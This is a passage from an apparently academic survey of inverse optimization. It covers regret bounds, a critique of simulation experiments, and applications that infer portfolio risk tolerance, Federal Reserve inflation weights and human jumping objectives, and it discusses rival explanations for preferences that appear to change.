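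Both methods require the observer to know V_T at least roughly. An observer who doesn't can run estimators with several step sizes in parallel and average their estimates, giving more weight to those with low past losses. For 10,000 periods, eight step sizes, each double the last, cover the range from no drift to the fastest possible drift. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound for exponential weighting shows that combining the eight estimators adds at most about 100 to the total loss of the best one, which is small compared with 1,420.

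Another way to keep the steps from shrinking too soon is to base their size on the number of mistakes instead of the number of periods. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, uses a gradient method that changes neither the estimate nor the step size after a correct prediction. The method assumes fixed weights, but the same rule would keep the steps large during a long run of correct predictions, which would help the estimate respond if the weights later jumped.

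### Regret for a fixed linear objective

Much stronger results hold for an agent who maximizes θ·x with fixed weights. In each period the observer recommends the allocation that is best under the current estimate, and then sees the agent's own choice x_t. Regret now means the total value lost by following the recommendations x̂_t instead,

θ·(x₁ − x̂₁) + … + θ·(x_T − x̂_T).

The observer never sees this number, because it depends on the true weights.

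Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider obtained the first such bound in 2017, of order √T. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, explain the argument. Apply gradient descent with g_t = x̂_t − x_t, and consider

s_t = (θ̂_t − θ)·(x̂_t − x_t).

Each s_t is the sum of two nonnegative shortfalls, that of the recommendation under the true weights and that of the agent's choice under the estimate. The gradient-descent inequality bounds the sum of the s_t by a constant times √T, so the regret can't exceed that bound.

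Gollapudi and colleagues improved this to d log T in 2021, where d is the number of weights, but their method needs more computation per period as the record grows. Sakaue and colleagues reached the same order with an online Newton step, whose work per period doesn't grow with T. This method records which directions it has already explored and takes shorter steps along them. It guarantees that

Σs_t ≤ (Cd log T)/η + ηΣs_t²

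for some constant C. Since s_t lies between 0 and some limit B, s_t² is at most Bs_t. Setting η = 1/(5B) gives Σs_t ≤ 5BCd log T + Σs_t/5, and therefore Σs_t ≤ 6.25BCd log T. The quadratic term, which could have been large, is only a fraction of the quantity we want to bound.

Gollapudi and colleagues also gave a bound that doesn't depend on T, but it grows exponentially in d log d. Much smaller bounds of this kind followed in 2026. Dewasurendra proved a bound of order d in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, using a method whose computation grows roughly like T^d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues reached the same order in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* with about d² operations per period. In September, Sakaue proved a bound of order √d for weights and allocations of length at most one, and showed that no method can improve on it by more than a constant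 factor.

The proof of the lower limit uses the first d periods. In period i, the agent chooses between +1 and −1 unit of use i, whose weight is randomly 1/√d or −1/√d. Earlier choices give no information about the new weight, so on average half of the recommendations are wrong. Each wrong one adds 2/√d to the loss, and the expected total is √d. Sakaue and colleagues had earlier given a lower limit of order d, but for allocations whose length grows like √d. Scaling those allocations down to length one reduces the limit to order √d.

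Sakaue's upper bound is 2²¹√d, or about two million times √d. The loss from one recommendation is at most 2, so the bound is uninformative for about the first million periods. In October, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) lowered the constant to 13 in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*. Their method stretches a measure of distance along each explored direction, which shortens later steps in that direction, and undoes a stretch once the estimate has moved far enough along it.

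| Method | Regret | Recommends from a weight estimate | Work per period beyond solving the forward problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (2017) | √T | yes | about d operations, plus a projection |
| Online Newton step (2025) | d log T | yes | about d² operations, plus a projection |
| Multiscale reward hedging (2026) | d | no | grows roughly like T^d |
| Variable metric (2026) | d | yes | about d² operations |
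| Multiscale matrix weights (2026) | √d | no | no polynomial limit known |
| Revocable variable metric (2026) | √d | yes | polynomial in d and T |

The third column matters as much as the second to someone who wants the weights. Sakaue's method compares allocations with one another and draws a recommendation at random from a calculated distribution. It performs well without producing an estimate of θ.

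### Weights that change every period

Total regret can stay bounded only because a fixed θ leaves a limited amount to learn. Suppose an agent chooses between +1 and −1, and the single weight θ is +1 or −1, redrawn at random each period. Past choices then contain no information about the next one. On average, half of the recommendations are wrong and each wrong one adds 2 to the regret, so the expected regret after T periods is T.

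If the weight is redrawn at random every m periods, the first recommendation after each redraw is wrong half the time, so the expected regret is at least T/m, which is about the path variation V_T. Any regret bound that covers all drifting weights must therefore grow with V_T.

The gradient-descent argument extends to drifting weights. If x_t is optimal under the current weights θ_t, then (θ̂_t − θ_t)·(x̂_t − x_t) is still the sum of two nonnegative shortfalls, and the dynamic inequality bounds that sum. With a constant step size tuned to V_T, the value lost is of order √(T(1 + V_T)). This bound is weaker than the results for fixed weights, but it needs no assumption about when or how the weights change.

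Some methods for fixed weights already contain a restart rule. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies agents who choose whole units from menus with a particular exchange structure, such as a fixed number of items out of d. If the agent could have swapped one unit of use i for one of use j but did not, use i must have the larger weight. When these comparisons form a cycle, at least one choice was not optimal, and the method starts again. With up to C suboptimal choices, the regret is of order (C + 1)d log d. A change in the ranking of the weights could also produce a cycle and trigger a restart, but the bound would then be of little use because many later choices could count toward C as errors under the old weights.

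### Agents who miss the optimum

Let Δ_T be the total value the agent loses over T periods by not choosing the best allocation under θ. Sakaue and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

d log T + √(Δ_T d log T).

Regret here compares the recommendations with the agent's choices, not with the best available choices. An agent who always chose zero would reveal nothing about θ, so the observer could not be expected to match the optimum.

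The method runs about log T copies of the Newton step with different learning rates and combines them, so the observer doesn't need to know Δ_T. The square root in the regret bound matters when the agent keeps making small mistakes. If the agent loses 0.01 per decision, Δ_T is 0.01T, and the bound with the square root still guarantees that the average regret approaches zero, while a bound proportional to Δ_T would not.

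*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, November 2026) removed the logarithm of T from the bound. For weights in the unit ball and menus of bounded size, the bound is of order √d + d^(1/4)√Δ_T. For nonnegative weights that sum to one, it is of order log(d + 1) + √(Δ_T log(d + 1)), so adding more goals to the objective makes the problem only slightly harder.

These results also cover weights that fluctuate a little around a fixed θ. If θ_t is always within 0.01 of θ and no two allocations on a menu are more than 2 apart, each choice is at most 0.02 worse than the best allocation under θ. But the regret is then measured under θ rather than the agent's weights at the time. If the weights drift steadily, Δ_T can become large for every fixed θ.

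### Low regret with the wrong weights

When a menu repeats, regret can stay at zero even though the observer's estimate is wrong. Suppose the agent's true w₁ is 0.65 and the observer's estimate is 0.35. On the first menu, both values imply the choice (4/3, 4/3), since both lie inside the same cone. As long as that menu repeats, the observer's recommendations match the agent's choices, so regret is zero and the estimate never changes. If the agent then faces the second menu, the observer recommends (0, 2), worth 0.70 to the agent, while the agent chooses (5/3, 0), worth about 1.08.

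Oki and Sakaue point out that components of the weights that don't affect the agent's choices can't be inferred accurately, so they regard regret as the appropriate measure. Regret is a reasonable measure if the goal is to make recommendations on similar menus, but it is less helpful for learning the agent's priorities or predicting choices from a different kind of menu.

Even the strongest regret guarantees give little assurance that the estimated weights are close to the true ones. Gupta and colleagues prove that their final estimate is within about 1.46R of the true weights, where R is the largest length the weights can have, but their starting estimate of zero was already within R. Kitaoka proves that the number of wrong recommendations is finite for whole-unit problems with a unique best choice. The estimate stops changing after the last mistake, whether or not it equals the true weights.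 The proof assumes that some weights explain every choice by a clear margin, but these need not be the true ones.

For curved objectives, a low loss can imply accurate weights if the problem is well conditioned in every period. When the decisions are exact, Cha's single-period bound implies that the mean squared error in the weights is at most the average loss divided by σ², where σ is now the smallest singular value over all periods. A total loss of 100 over 10,000 periods therefore limits the root-mean-square error to 0.1 if σ = 1, but only to 1 if σ = 0.1.

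### Regret in Cha's experiments

Cha ran the gradient method with shrinking steps on the two synthetic benchmarks. The table gives the regret in projected-gradient loss. Its last row is for data without recording errors.

| True weights | 5 uses, 2 constraints: periods | Regret | 4 uses, 1 constraint: periods | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 200 | 15.02 | 400 | 24.83 |
| Constant | 800 | 39.81 | 1,600 | 39.81 |
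| V_T = 0.010 | 400 | 24.69 | 800 | 24.68 |
| V_T = 0.148 (left) or 0.757 (right) | 800 | 148.27 | 1,600 | 278.48 |

The benchmarks have different constraints and limits on the weights, yet two of the four regrets are the same or almost the same at horizons that differ by a factor of two. Cha also divides each regret by √T(1 + V_T). For the second benchmark's regret of 39.81, the reported ratio is 1.41, which is correct for 800 periods but not for the listed 1,600, where it would be 1.00. Similarly, the ratio for 24.68 fits 400 periods, not the listed 800. These horizons are probably wrong. But correcting them would leave two benchmarks with the same regret at the same horizon, so the table may contain one benchmark's results under both names.

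The ratios in the last row are also wrong. Cha reports 1.30 and 2.75, but the table's figures give 4.57 and 3.96, so Cha's observation that the ratio stays low over the tested horizons has weaker support than it seems.

Cha labels this last row as drift of order √T, but the actual path variations are far below √800 (about 28) and √1,600 (40), so the experiment hardly tests the regime in which the bound becomes uninformative. The regret also grows faster than √T, with Cha's fitted exponents running from 0.675 to 0.758, compared with 0.5 in the static bound. This is consistent with an upper bound over a limited range of horizons, and Cha does not treat the exponents as estimates of the long-run rate.

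Recording errors increase regret much more than they distort the estimated weights. In the first benchmark's last row, raising the error variance from 0 to 0.05 increases regret from 148 to 281, while the average distance between estimated and true weights rises only from 1.13 to 1.18.

### Faster drift and sudden shocks

In another experiment without noise, Cha multiplied the movements of the true weights by 0.5, 1 and 2. Decision regret is again the loss from acting on the estimated weights.

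| Benchmark | V_T | Average error in the weights | Regret in projected-gradient loss | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 uses, 2 constraints | 0.915 | 0.900 | 163 | 444 |
| 5 uses, 2 constraints | 1.831 | 1.184 | 252 | 827 |
| 5 uses, 2 constraints | 3.661 | 1.788 | 680 | 1,941 |
| 4 uses, 1 constraint | 0.915 | 1.784 | 1.09 | 626 |
| 4 uses, 1 constraint | 1.831 | 1.961 | 36.8 | 1,279 |
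| 4 uses, 1 constraint | 3.661 | 2.583 | 246 | 2,410 |

All the errors grow with drift, but slow drift doesn't explain most of the error. With constant weights and no noise, Cha's estimates were already off by 0.51 in the first benchmark and 1.25 in the second.

With the slowest drift in the second benchmark, the regret in projected-gradient loss is only 1.09, but the average error in the weights is 1.78, slightly more than the largest possible error from guessing 1 for every weight. The decision regret is also high. One possible reason for this mismatch is that Cha's projector ignores errors along the capacity direction even when there is spare capacity, and such errors change how much the agent would use in total. Another is that some uses received nothing, which would give even the true weights a positive loss and make the regret look small.

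Cha also made the weights jump once, by three different amounts, and followed the error afterwards.

| Benchmark | Shock scale | Baseline error | Peak error | Late error | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 uses, 2 constraints | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.949 | 0 |
| 5 uses, 2 constraints | 1 | 0.809 | 0.897 | 0.915 | 0 |
| 5 uses, 2 constraints | 2 | 0.840 | 1.018 | 1.009 | 145.9 |
| 4 uses, 1 constraint | 0.5 | 1.431 | 1.498 | 1.559 | 0 |
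| 4 uses, 1 constraint | 1 | 1.582 | 1.701 | 1.777 | 0 |
| 4 uses, 1 constraint | 2 | 1.527 | 1.730 | 1.789 | over 200 |

After the largest shock, the first benchmark took 146 periods on average to recover, with a 95% margin of 125 either way. The second did not recover within the 200 periods Cha tracked.

The recovery times of zero are misleading. In all four of those cases, the late error is higher than both the baseline and the reported peak. A zero probably means the error never rose enough to count as a disturbance, not that the estimator adapted immediately.

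The shock may explain only part of the late errors. If the true weights kept drifting after the shock, the error could have risen even without it, and the table has no run without a shock for comparison. Shrinking steps would also slow the recovery, but Cha did not test a constant step or restarts, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the delay either would have removed.

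## Preference paths estimated from real data, and rival explanations

An experimenter can compare estimated weights with the true ones in a simulation, but nobody knows the true weights behind real decisions. An estimated path can also move because the observer is wrong about the agent's situation. This can easily happen when the agent chooses between two assets.

An investor divides a portfolio between two uncorrelated assets. The first has a variance of 0.04 and an expected return of 0.08, the second a variance of 0.01 and an expected return of 0.03. The investor minimizes half the portfolio's variance minus r times its expected return, where r is the investor's risk tolerance. With a share s in the first asset, this is

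½[0.04s² + 0.01(1 − s)²] − r[0.08s + 0.03(1 − s)].

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.05s − 0.01 − 0.05r = 0, so s = r + 0.2. A share of 60% implies r = 0.4.

But suppose the investor expected a return of 0.13 from the first asset. Then s = 2r + 0.2, and the same 60% implies r = 0.2. If an investor with r = 0.2 first expects 0.08 and later 0.13, the share rises from 40% to 60%. An observer who keeps using 0.08 concludes that risk tolerance has doubled. Beliefs about risk have the same effect. An investor who thought the first asset's variance was 0.02 would hold 60% with r = 0.16.

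If the investor believes that expected returns differ by g, then s = 0.2 + 20gr. We can recover only the product of the belief g and the preference r from the share s.

Using more assets helps detect mistaken beliefs, but not all of them. A portfolio of n assets has n − 1 free weights and r accounts for one of them, so most mistaken beliefs would leave a misfit. However, if the investor believes that every difference in expected return is twice as large as the observer thinks, the model still fits perfectly and the estimate of r is twice its true value.

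Even when the beliefs are right, preferences can't be recovered exactly from a corner allocation. Without short selling, s can't exceed 1, so a share of 100% shows only that r is at least 0.8.

### Risk tolerance in seven mutual funds

Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, applied the many-asset version of this model to mutual funds. The fund is assumed to

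minimize ½xᵀQx − r c·x subject to x ≥ 0 and x₁ + … + xₙ = 1,

where Q holds the covariances of the returns and c the expected returns. Both come from past prices, so the average past return stands in for whatever the fund's manager expected. After each new portfolio, the estimate follows the implicit update rule of Dong and colleagues, with a step size of λ/√t in period t.

The first test used portfolios that Yu and colleagues generated with known values of r. With the best settings, the average squared relative error was below 10⁻⁹. This accuracy is possible only away from corners, because r = 1 and r = 10 give the same portfolio in the two-asset example.

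They also used this test to choose λ from values between 100 and 10,000. A large λ works better with exact portfolios, because the only error to remove is in the starting guess. In the two-asset example, even λ = 100 gives the previous estimate a weight of less than 2% after 44 portfolios. The method then nearly inverts each period separately, and is almost as sensitive to errors as separate inversion.

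A harder test used portfolios from an automated trading program, which managed S&P 500 stocks toward a fixed target return of 10%, 20% or 30% a year. Portfolios had 10, 50 or 100 stocks, giving nine combinations of target and size, each with 425 daily portfolios from April 2019 to December 2020. Higher targets generally led to higher estimates of r, as they should. But three of the nine estimated paths swung sharply around March 2020, even though the targets had not changed.

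Yu and colleagues suggest that the program may have switched its behaviour when the market changed, and that the ban on short selling may have contributed. A fixed target return can also produce such swings on its own, because it does not correspond to a fixed r. In the two-asset example, a target of 0.06 requires a 60% share, which implies r = 0.4. If the first asset's variance doubles, the investor still needs a 60% share, but that share now implies r = 0.88, even though the investor's goal has not changed.

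For the mutual funds, the study used quarterly holdings from March 2010 to December 2020 and prices from July 2001 onward. The estimated paths cover the last 24 quarters. The seven funds together held 2,236 assets, too many for the method, so Yu and colleagues grouped them into either 11 industry sectors or five statistical factors.

In the sector version, the two funds that track the S&P 500 had a risk tolerance between 0.2 and 0.5, and some actively managed funds had values above 0.5. The sector paths are volatile while the factor paths are smooth, so how stable a fund's preference appears depends partly on how the observer groups its holdings. The bands around the paths show how much the estimates change when the start of the price history moves by up to 11 months. They don't include any other source of error.

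Yu and colleagues then compared their estimates with two standard measures of risk. The first, a version of the inverse Sharpe ratio, divides the portfolio's variance by its expected return. It is a weak check because it uses the same Q, c and x as the estimate. If no constraint were binding, stationarity would give Qx = rc. Multiplying both sides by xᵀ gives xᵀQx = r c·x, so the ratio would equal r. The constraint that the shares sum to one makes the two numbers differ (0.27 and 0.4 in the two-asset example), but they are still not independent.

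The second measure is beta, a fund's exposure to movements of the whole market. Averaged over 2019 and 2020, the betas ran from 1.0 for the two index funds to 1.3 for a small-company fund. Ranking the funds by average r gave nearly the same order as ranking them by beta. This is better evidence, because the betas come from outside the model. But it covers only differences between funds, and a method could rank the seven funds correctly while getting every change over time wrong.

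The index funds give a particular reason for doubt, because their managers hold what the index contains, whatever returns they expect. If a fund must hold 60% of the first asset and the observer's estimate of g rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the implied r falls from 0.4 to 0.2, even though nobody at the fund has made a decision. The implied r for the two index funds moves between 0.2 and 0.5, and this movement may largely reflect changes in the observer's estimate of g.

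### Simulated investors and two exchange-traded funds

Cha and colleagues, whose identifiability theorem needed repair, tried to jointly recover risk aversion, sensitivity to trading costs, and a penalty on carbon-intensive assets. They simulated 100 runs, each with ten assets and 100 portfolios. Three common factors and asset-specific noise drove the returns.

The table compares their errors with those of an observer who ignores the portfolios and always guesses the average preference. This observer assumes that the simulation used each of its listed preference values equally often.

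| Preference (range of true values) | Bias | Mean squared error | Mean squared error of the constant guess | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion (1 to 10) | 4.33 | 28.99 | 9.56 | 0% |
| Trading cost (0 to 0.5) | −0.26 | 0.104 | 0.037 | 100% |
| Carbon penalty (0 to 2) | −0.18 | 0.490 | 0.547 | 0% |

For two of the three preferences, the constant guess is about three times as accurate. Cha and colleagues describe the trading cost as highly identifiable, but the bias in its estimates is slightly larger than the average true cost of about 0.23, so the estimates were probably close to zero most of the time. A second set of intervals for the trading cost, calculated under market shocks, contained the true value only 32% to 35% of the time, and at least half of them had zero length.

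The design may explain some of this. As described, each run draws the expected returns and covariances once, so the investor faces nearly the same options 100 times and repetition adds little information. Preferences also stay fixed within each run, and the shocks in the study affect markets, so the simulations do not test whether the method can follow a changing preference.

In their example with market data, Cha and colleagues used 2007 to 2024 prices for two exchange-traded funds, one for large US companies and one for emerging markets. They assumed an equally weighted portfolio, a risk aversion of 3 and a trading cost of 0.2%, and calculated how far utility would fall if the cost doubled or the variances rose by half. They used no data on investors' decisions and inferred no preferences.

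They report that the cost shock did more harm in every three-year block, although their discussion section also concludes that volatility matters more. Which shock does more harm depends on the unit of time. Doubling the cost lowers utility by 0.002, and raising the variance by half lowers utility by 0.75 times the original variance. If annual volatility is 20%, the annual variance is 0.04 and the volatility shock lowers utility by 0.03, fifteen times as much as the cost shock. With daily returns, the variance is about 0.00016 and the cost shock does more harm, but only because the investor is then paying 0.2% every day.

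### Constraints, adjustment costs, habits and omitted goals

The observer may not see constraints such as an index fund's mandate or a cap on an asset's share of the portfolio. If a cap limits the first asset to 60%, an investor with r = 0.7 would like to hold 90% but stops at 60%, and the observer infers r = 0.4. If the cap is later dropped, the estimate jumps to 0.7.

Adjustment costs have the opposite effect and make jumps in preference look like drift. Suppose changing the share from its previous value s₀ adds 0.025(s − s₀)² to the investor's objective. The best share is then halfway between s₀ and r + 0.2. If r jumps from 0.2 to 0.4, the share moves from 40% to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. An observer who ignores the cost infers that r rose gradually, to 0.3, 0.35 and then 0.375. If the cost is instead proportional to the amount traded, small changes in r cause no trade, and the estimated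 preference looks more stable than the true one.

With habits, what an agent wants now depends on what it did before. For example, an agent with an ample budget might choose x_t = 3 + 0.5x_{t−1}, because using something makes it want more next time. Its use settles at 6. If a shortage then forces use down to 4 for one period, the next choices are 5, 5.5 and 5.75. Someone who infers the preference weight from each choice separately would conclude that the preference fell and slowly recovered, even though the rule behind the choices never changed.

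The agent may also have a goal that the model leaves out. If the investor likes the first asset for ethical reasons, and this adds 0.01 to the objective per unit of share, a 60% share implies r = 0.2. An estimated change in r could then come from a change in those ethical concerns.

The table lists several investors who all hold 60% in the first asset. In each case, the observer infers r = 0.4.

| What the observer has missed | True r | Data that could reveal it |
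|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | |
| The investor expects a return of 0.13 | 0.2 | a survey of expectations |
| A rule caps the share at 60% | 0.4 or more | the rule itself, or choices after it changes |
| The investor held 40% before and faces the quadratic adjustment cost | 0.6 | later portfolios under unchanged conditions |
| The investor has an ethical reason to hold the asset | 0.2 | choices between assets with equal risk and return |

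### The Federal Reserve's weight on inflation

All of these rivals come up in research on central banks. Lakdawala (2012), in *Essays in Monetary Policy*, estimated how much the US Federal Reserve cared about inflation relative to output. In his model, the bank sets the interest rate to minimize the discounted sum of future values of

α_t(inflation − 2)² + (output gap)² + ν(change in the interest rate)².

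The output gap is the percentage difference between actual output and the economy's potential output. Two estimated equations serve as the menu. One relates inflation to past inflation and the past output gap, and the other relates the output gap to its own past values and past interest rates. The weight α_t follows a random walk. The data cover 168 quarters, starting in the mid-1960s.

The estimated α_t was about 4 in the mid-1970s and about 12 in the early 1990s, then gradually declined. It started to rise around 1977, two years before Paul Volcker, known for his opposition to inflation, became chairman. Lakdawala concludes that a single abrupt change at Volcker's appointment is the wrong model, and the journal version, *Changes in Federal Reserve preferences* (2016), keeps that conclusion.

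The early start is weak evidence for it, because a random-walk smoother would show a rise before 1979 even if the preference had jumped suddenly that year. Smoothing explains the decline in the 1990s less easily. The assumed speed of drift also affects the size of the swings, though Lakdawala found that it hardly affected their timing.

Mistaken beliefs are the main rival explanation to changing preferences. A central bank that wrongly thinks output is far below potential will keep interest rates low even if it strongly dislikes inflation. Lakdawala calculates the output gap from the Congressional Budget Office's measure of potential output, which for the early years was necessarily reconstructed later. If policymakers at the time saw a larger gap, their error would appear in the estimates as tolerance of inflation. Lakdawala acknowledges that earlier work gives ample evidence of policy mistakes,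 and calls for a framework that includes both explanations.

His model includes an adjustment cost, the term with ν. Its estimated weight, rescaled to match other studies, is about 50, compared with 0.005 and 37 in two of the earlier estimates he cites. Economists disagree about whether central banks really want to avoid changing rates or persistent shocks only make it look that way.

Past promises can be an unseen constraint on policy. In *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?*, Debortoli and Lakdawala (2016) find that the Federal Reserve occasionally abandons its announced plan and makes a new one. They reject both the view that it always keeps to its plans and the view that it plans afresh every period. When it abandons a plan, policy can change abruptly even though the bank's goals have not.

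The list of goals is also uncertain. Shapiro and Wilson (2019), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, estimated the goals of the Federal Reserve's policy committee from the tone of its internal meetings rather than from its decisions. Between 2000 and 2013, the committee's discontent depended strongly on output growth and the stock market, and less on economic slack. If so, in a model without stock prices, a rate cut after a stock-market fall could look like a lower weight on inflation. They also estimated the committee's inflation target at about 1.5%, while Lakdawala fixes it at 2%. He argues that changing the target would shift only the constant in the bank's interest-rate rule, whereas changing α_t also alters how strongly rates respond to inflation and output.

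Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) allow the objective to take more forms in a study of the People's Bank of China from 1996 to 2022. They consider four kinds of loss for each of inflation, output and debt levels, including losses that treat overshooting and undershooting differently and losses that ignore small deviations. This gives 64 models, all with priorities that can change over time, and they choose among them with a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. This comparison guards against using the wrong form of loss for these three goals, but not against omitting a goal from all 64 models.

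### Changing goals within a single jump

In *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) looked for objectives that change within one second of movement. They recorded nearly 800 standing jumps by 22 people, with targets at 55%, 70% and 85% of each person's longest jump. They assumed that the body minimizes a weighted sum of 17 costs, such as joint torque, kinetic energy and toe speed. They estimated the weights by minimizing the KKT residual in a 0.2-second window, moved the window along the jump in 0.05-second steps, and averaged the overlapping estimates.

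During takeoff, the largest weights were on the height of the body's centre of mass and its forward speed relative to the toes. In flight, the forward speed of the toes dominated, and after landing the height of the centre of mass became important again. The estimated weights also varied with target distance. When an algorithm grouped the jumps by their weight paths, jumps by the same person tended to fall into the same group, so the paths capture something stable about individual style.

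It is less clear whether the estimated preferences capture the jumper's priorities. Once the feet leave the ground, gravity determines the path of the centre of mass, and the jumper can't change it until landing, so the movement in flight reveals almost nothing about how much the jumper cares about that path. A jumper whose only goal throughout was to land on the target without falling would also control different parts of the body at different moments, because which parts can be controlled changes during the jump.

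The weights also depend on how the costs are scaled. Westermann and colleagues divided each cost by its range during flight. When they used the range during takeoff, landing or the whole jump instead, a single cost usually received nearly all the weight. They take this as a sign that the other phases are unsuitable for scaling, but it also means that the size of a weight has little meaning unless we know how the costs were scaled.

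*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly divides an arm movement into equal time windows and fits separate cost weights to each. It assumes that people don't follow a single cost function throughout a movement. The fit can't confirm this assumption, because separate weights always fit at least as well as constant ones.

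### The case for holding tastes fixed

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that researchers treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and so not explain behaviour by changes in taste. A change in taste can explain any change in behaviour after the fact, so such an explanation rules out very little. Assuming fixed tastes forces researchers to look for changes in prices, incomes, information or skills, which they can check against other data.

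They also argued that many apparent changes in taste are changes in what people can do. Someone who listens to a lot of music learns to get more enjoyment from each hour of it, and so listens more over time. In their account, this person's desire for musical enjoyment stays constant, but the same enjoyment takes less time to obtain.

A study of electricity use fits this view well. Saez-Gallego and Morales (2016), in *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization*, simulated 100 buildings with heat pumps that respond to hourly prices. They modelled the buildings as one consumer who chooses how much power to buy in each of 20 blocks, to

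maximize the sum over blocks of x_b(u_b − p),

where p is the price and u_b the value of power in block b. The observer doesn't know the values u_b or the upper and lower limits on total consumption. All of them can change every hour, but only as linear functions of known quantities such as the time of day, the outside temperature and past consumption.

The method first fits the limits and then finds the values that make consumption within them as close to optimal as possible. A penalty determines how wide the limits are, and Saez-Gallego and Morales chose the penalty based on how well the model forecast a separate week. They trained the model on three weeks of hourly data and forecast one hour ahead for five days. For buildings where the temperature could vary within a 2 °C range, the forecast error was 8.9% of the range of consumption, compared with 13.1% for a standard time-series model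 with the same information. For buildings without this flexibility, the price had almost no effect, and both models had an error of about 10.1%.

The estimated value of electricity changes from hour to hour, but this can happen even if preferences stay fixed. The simulated heat pumps minimize the cost of power plus a penalty for leaving the comfort range, and cold weather makes power more valuable because staying warm takes more of it. A model of the demand for warmth could keep preferences fixed and put the weather into the constraints. Saez-Gallego and Morales did not need such a model because they wanted forecasts, and they accept that theirs misdescribes how the buildings' power use is decided.

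Researchers who study taste change can reply that explanations based on fixed tastes are just as flexible when skills and beliefs are unobserved, since a hidden stock of musical skill can be adjusted after the fact as freely as a taste. They can also measure how much taste change the data require, as the tobacco study did, although Stigler and Becker would presumably have attributed its result to changed beliefs about health.

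Fixed preferences are a less natural assumption for an institution. The members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee change, as does the political pressure on them, and Lakdawala gives both as reasons to expect α_t to move. The committee's preferences could change even if each member's stayed constant.

### Data that separate the explanations

Surveys can measure beliefs directly. In the two-asset example, r = 0.02/g for a 60% share, so asking the investor about expected returns is enough to separate r from g. If the reported g is 10% too high, the estimated r is about 9% too low. For a central bank, staff forecasts prepared before each meeting can serve the same purpose, because they show what policymakers knew at the time. Shapiro and Wilson avoid part of the problem because their approach requires neither a model of the economy nor a record of policy decisions.

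A constraint that changes on a known date provides a different test. If a fund drops its 60% cap and the share stays at 60%, the cap was probably not binding and r = 0.4 is plausible. If the share immediately rises to 90%, the investor's preference r was probably never 0.4. Beliefs may have changed on the same date, so an observer can also compare agents whose constraint changed with similar agents whose constraint did not.

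Held-out choices help only if the rival explanations predict different choices. An investor with r = 0.4 who expects a return difference of 0.05 and another with r = 0.2 who expects 0.10 both hold 60% in the first asset. If its variance doubles, both reduce their share to one-third, so a successful forecast of that choice would not distinguish them.

A known payment would distinguish the two investors. If a cut in fees adds 0.02 to the first asset's return, and both investors know it, the first investor raises that asset's share to 76% and the second raises it only to 68%. Their responses depend only on r, because they are certain of the size of the payment.

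To detect adjustment costs or habits, the observer needs several decisions after a change known to be temporary. When the old conditions return, an investor with neither goes straight back to the old portfolio. An investor with adjustment costs returns in steps, and the observer can infer the cost from the size of the steps. In the earlier example, each step covers half the remaining distance, so three or four accurately recorded portfolios would be enough to show the pattern. Collecting them from quarterly reports would take about a year, and beliefs and preferences would have to stay constant during that time.
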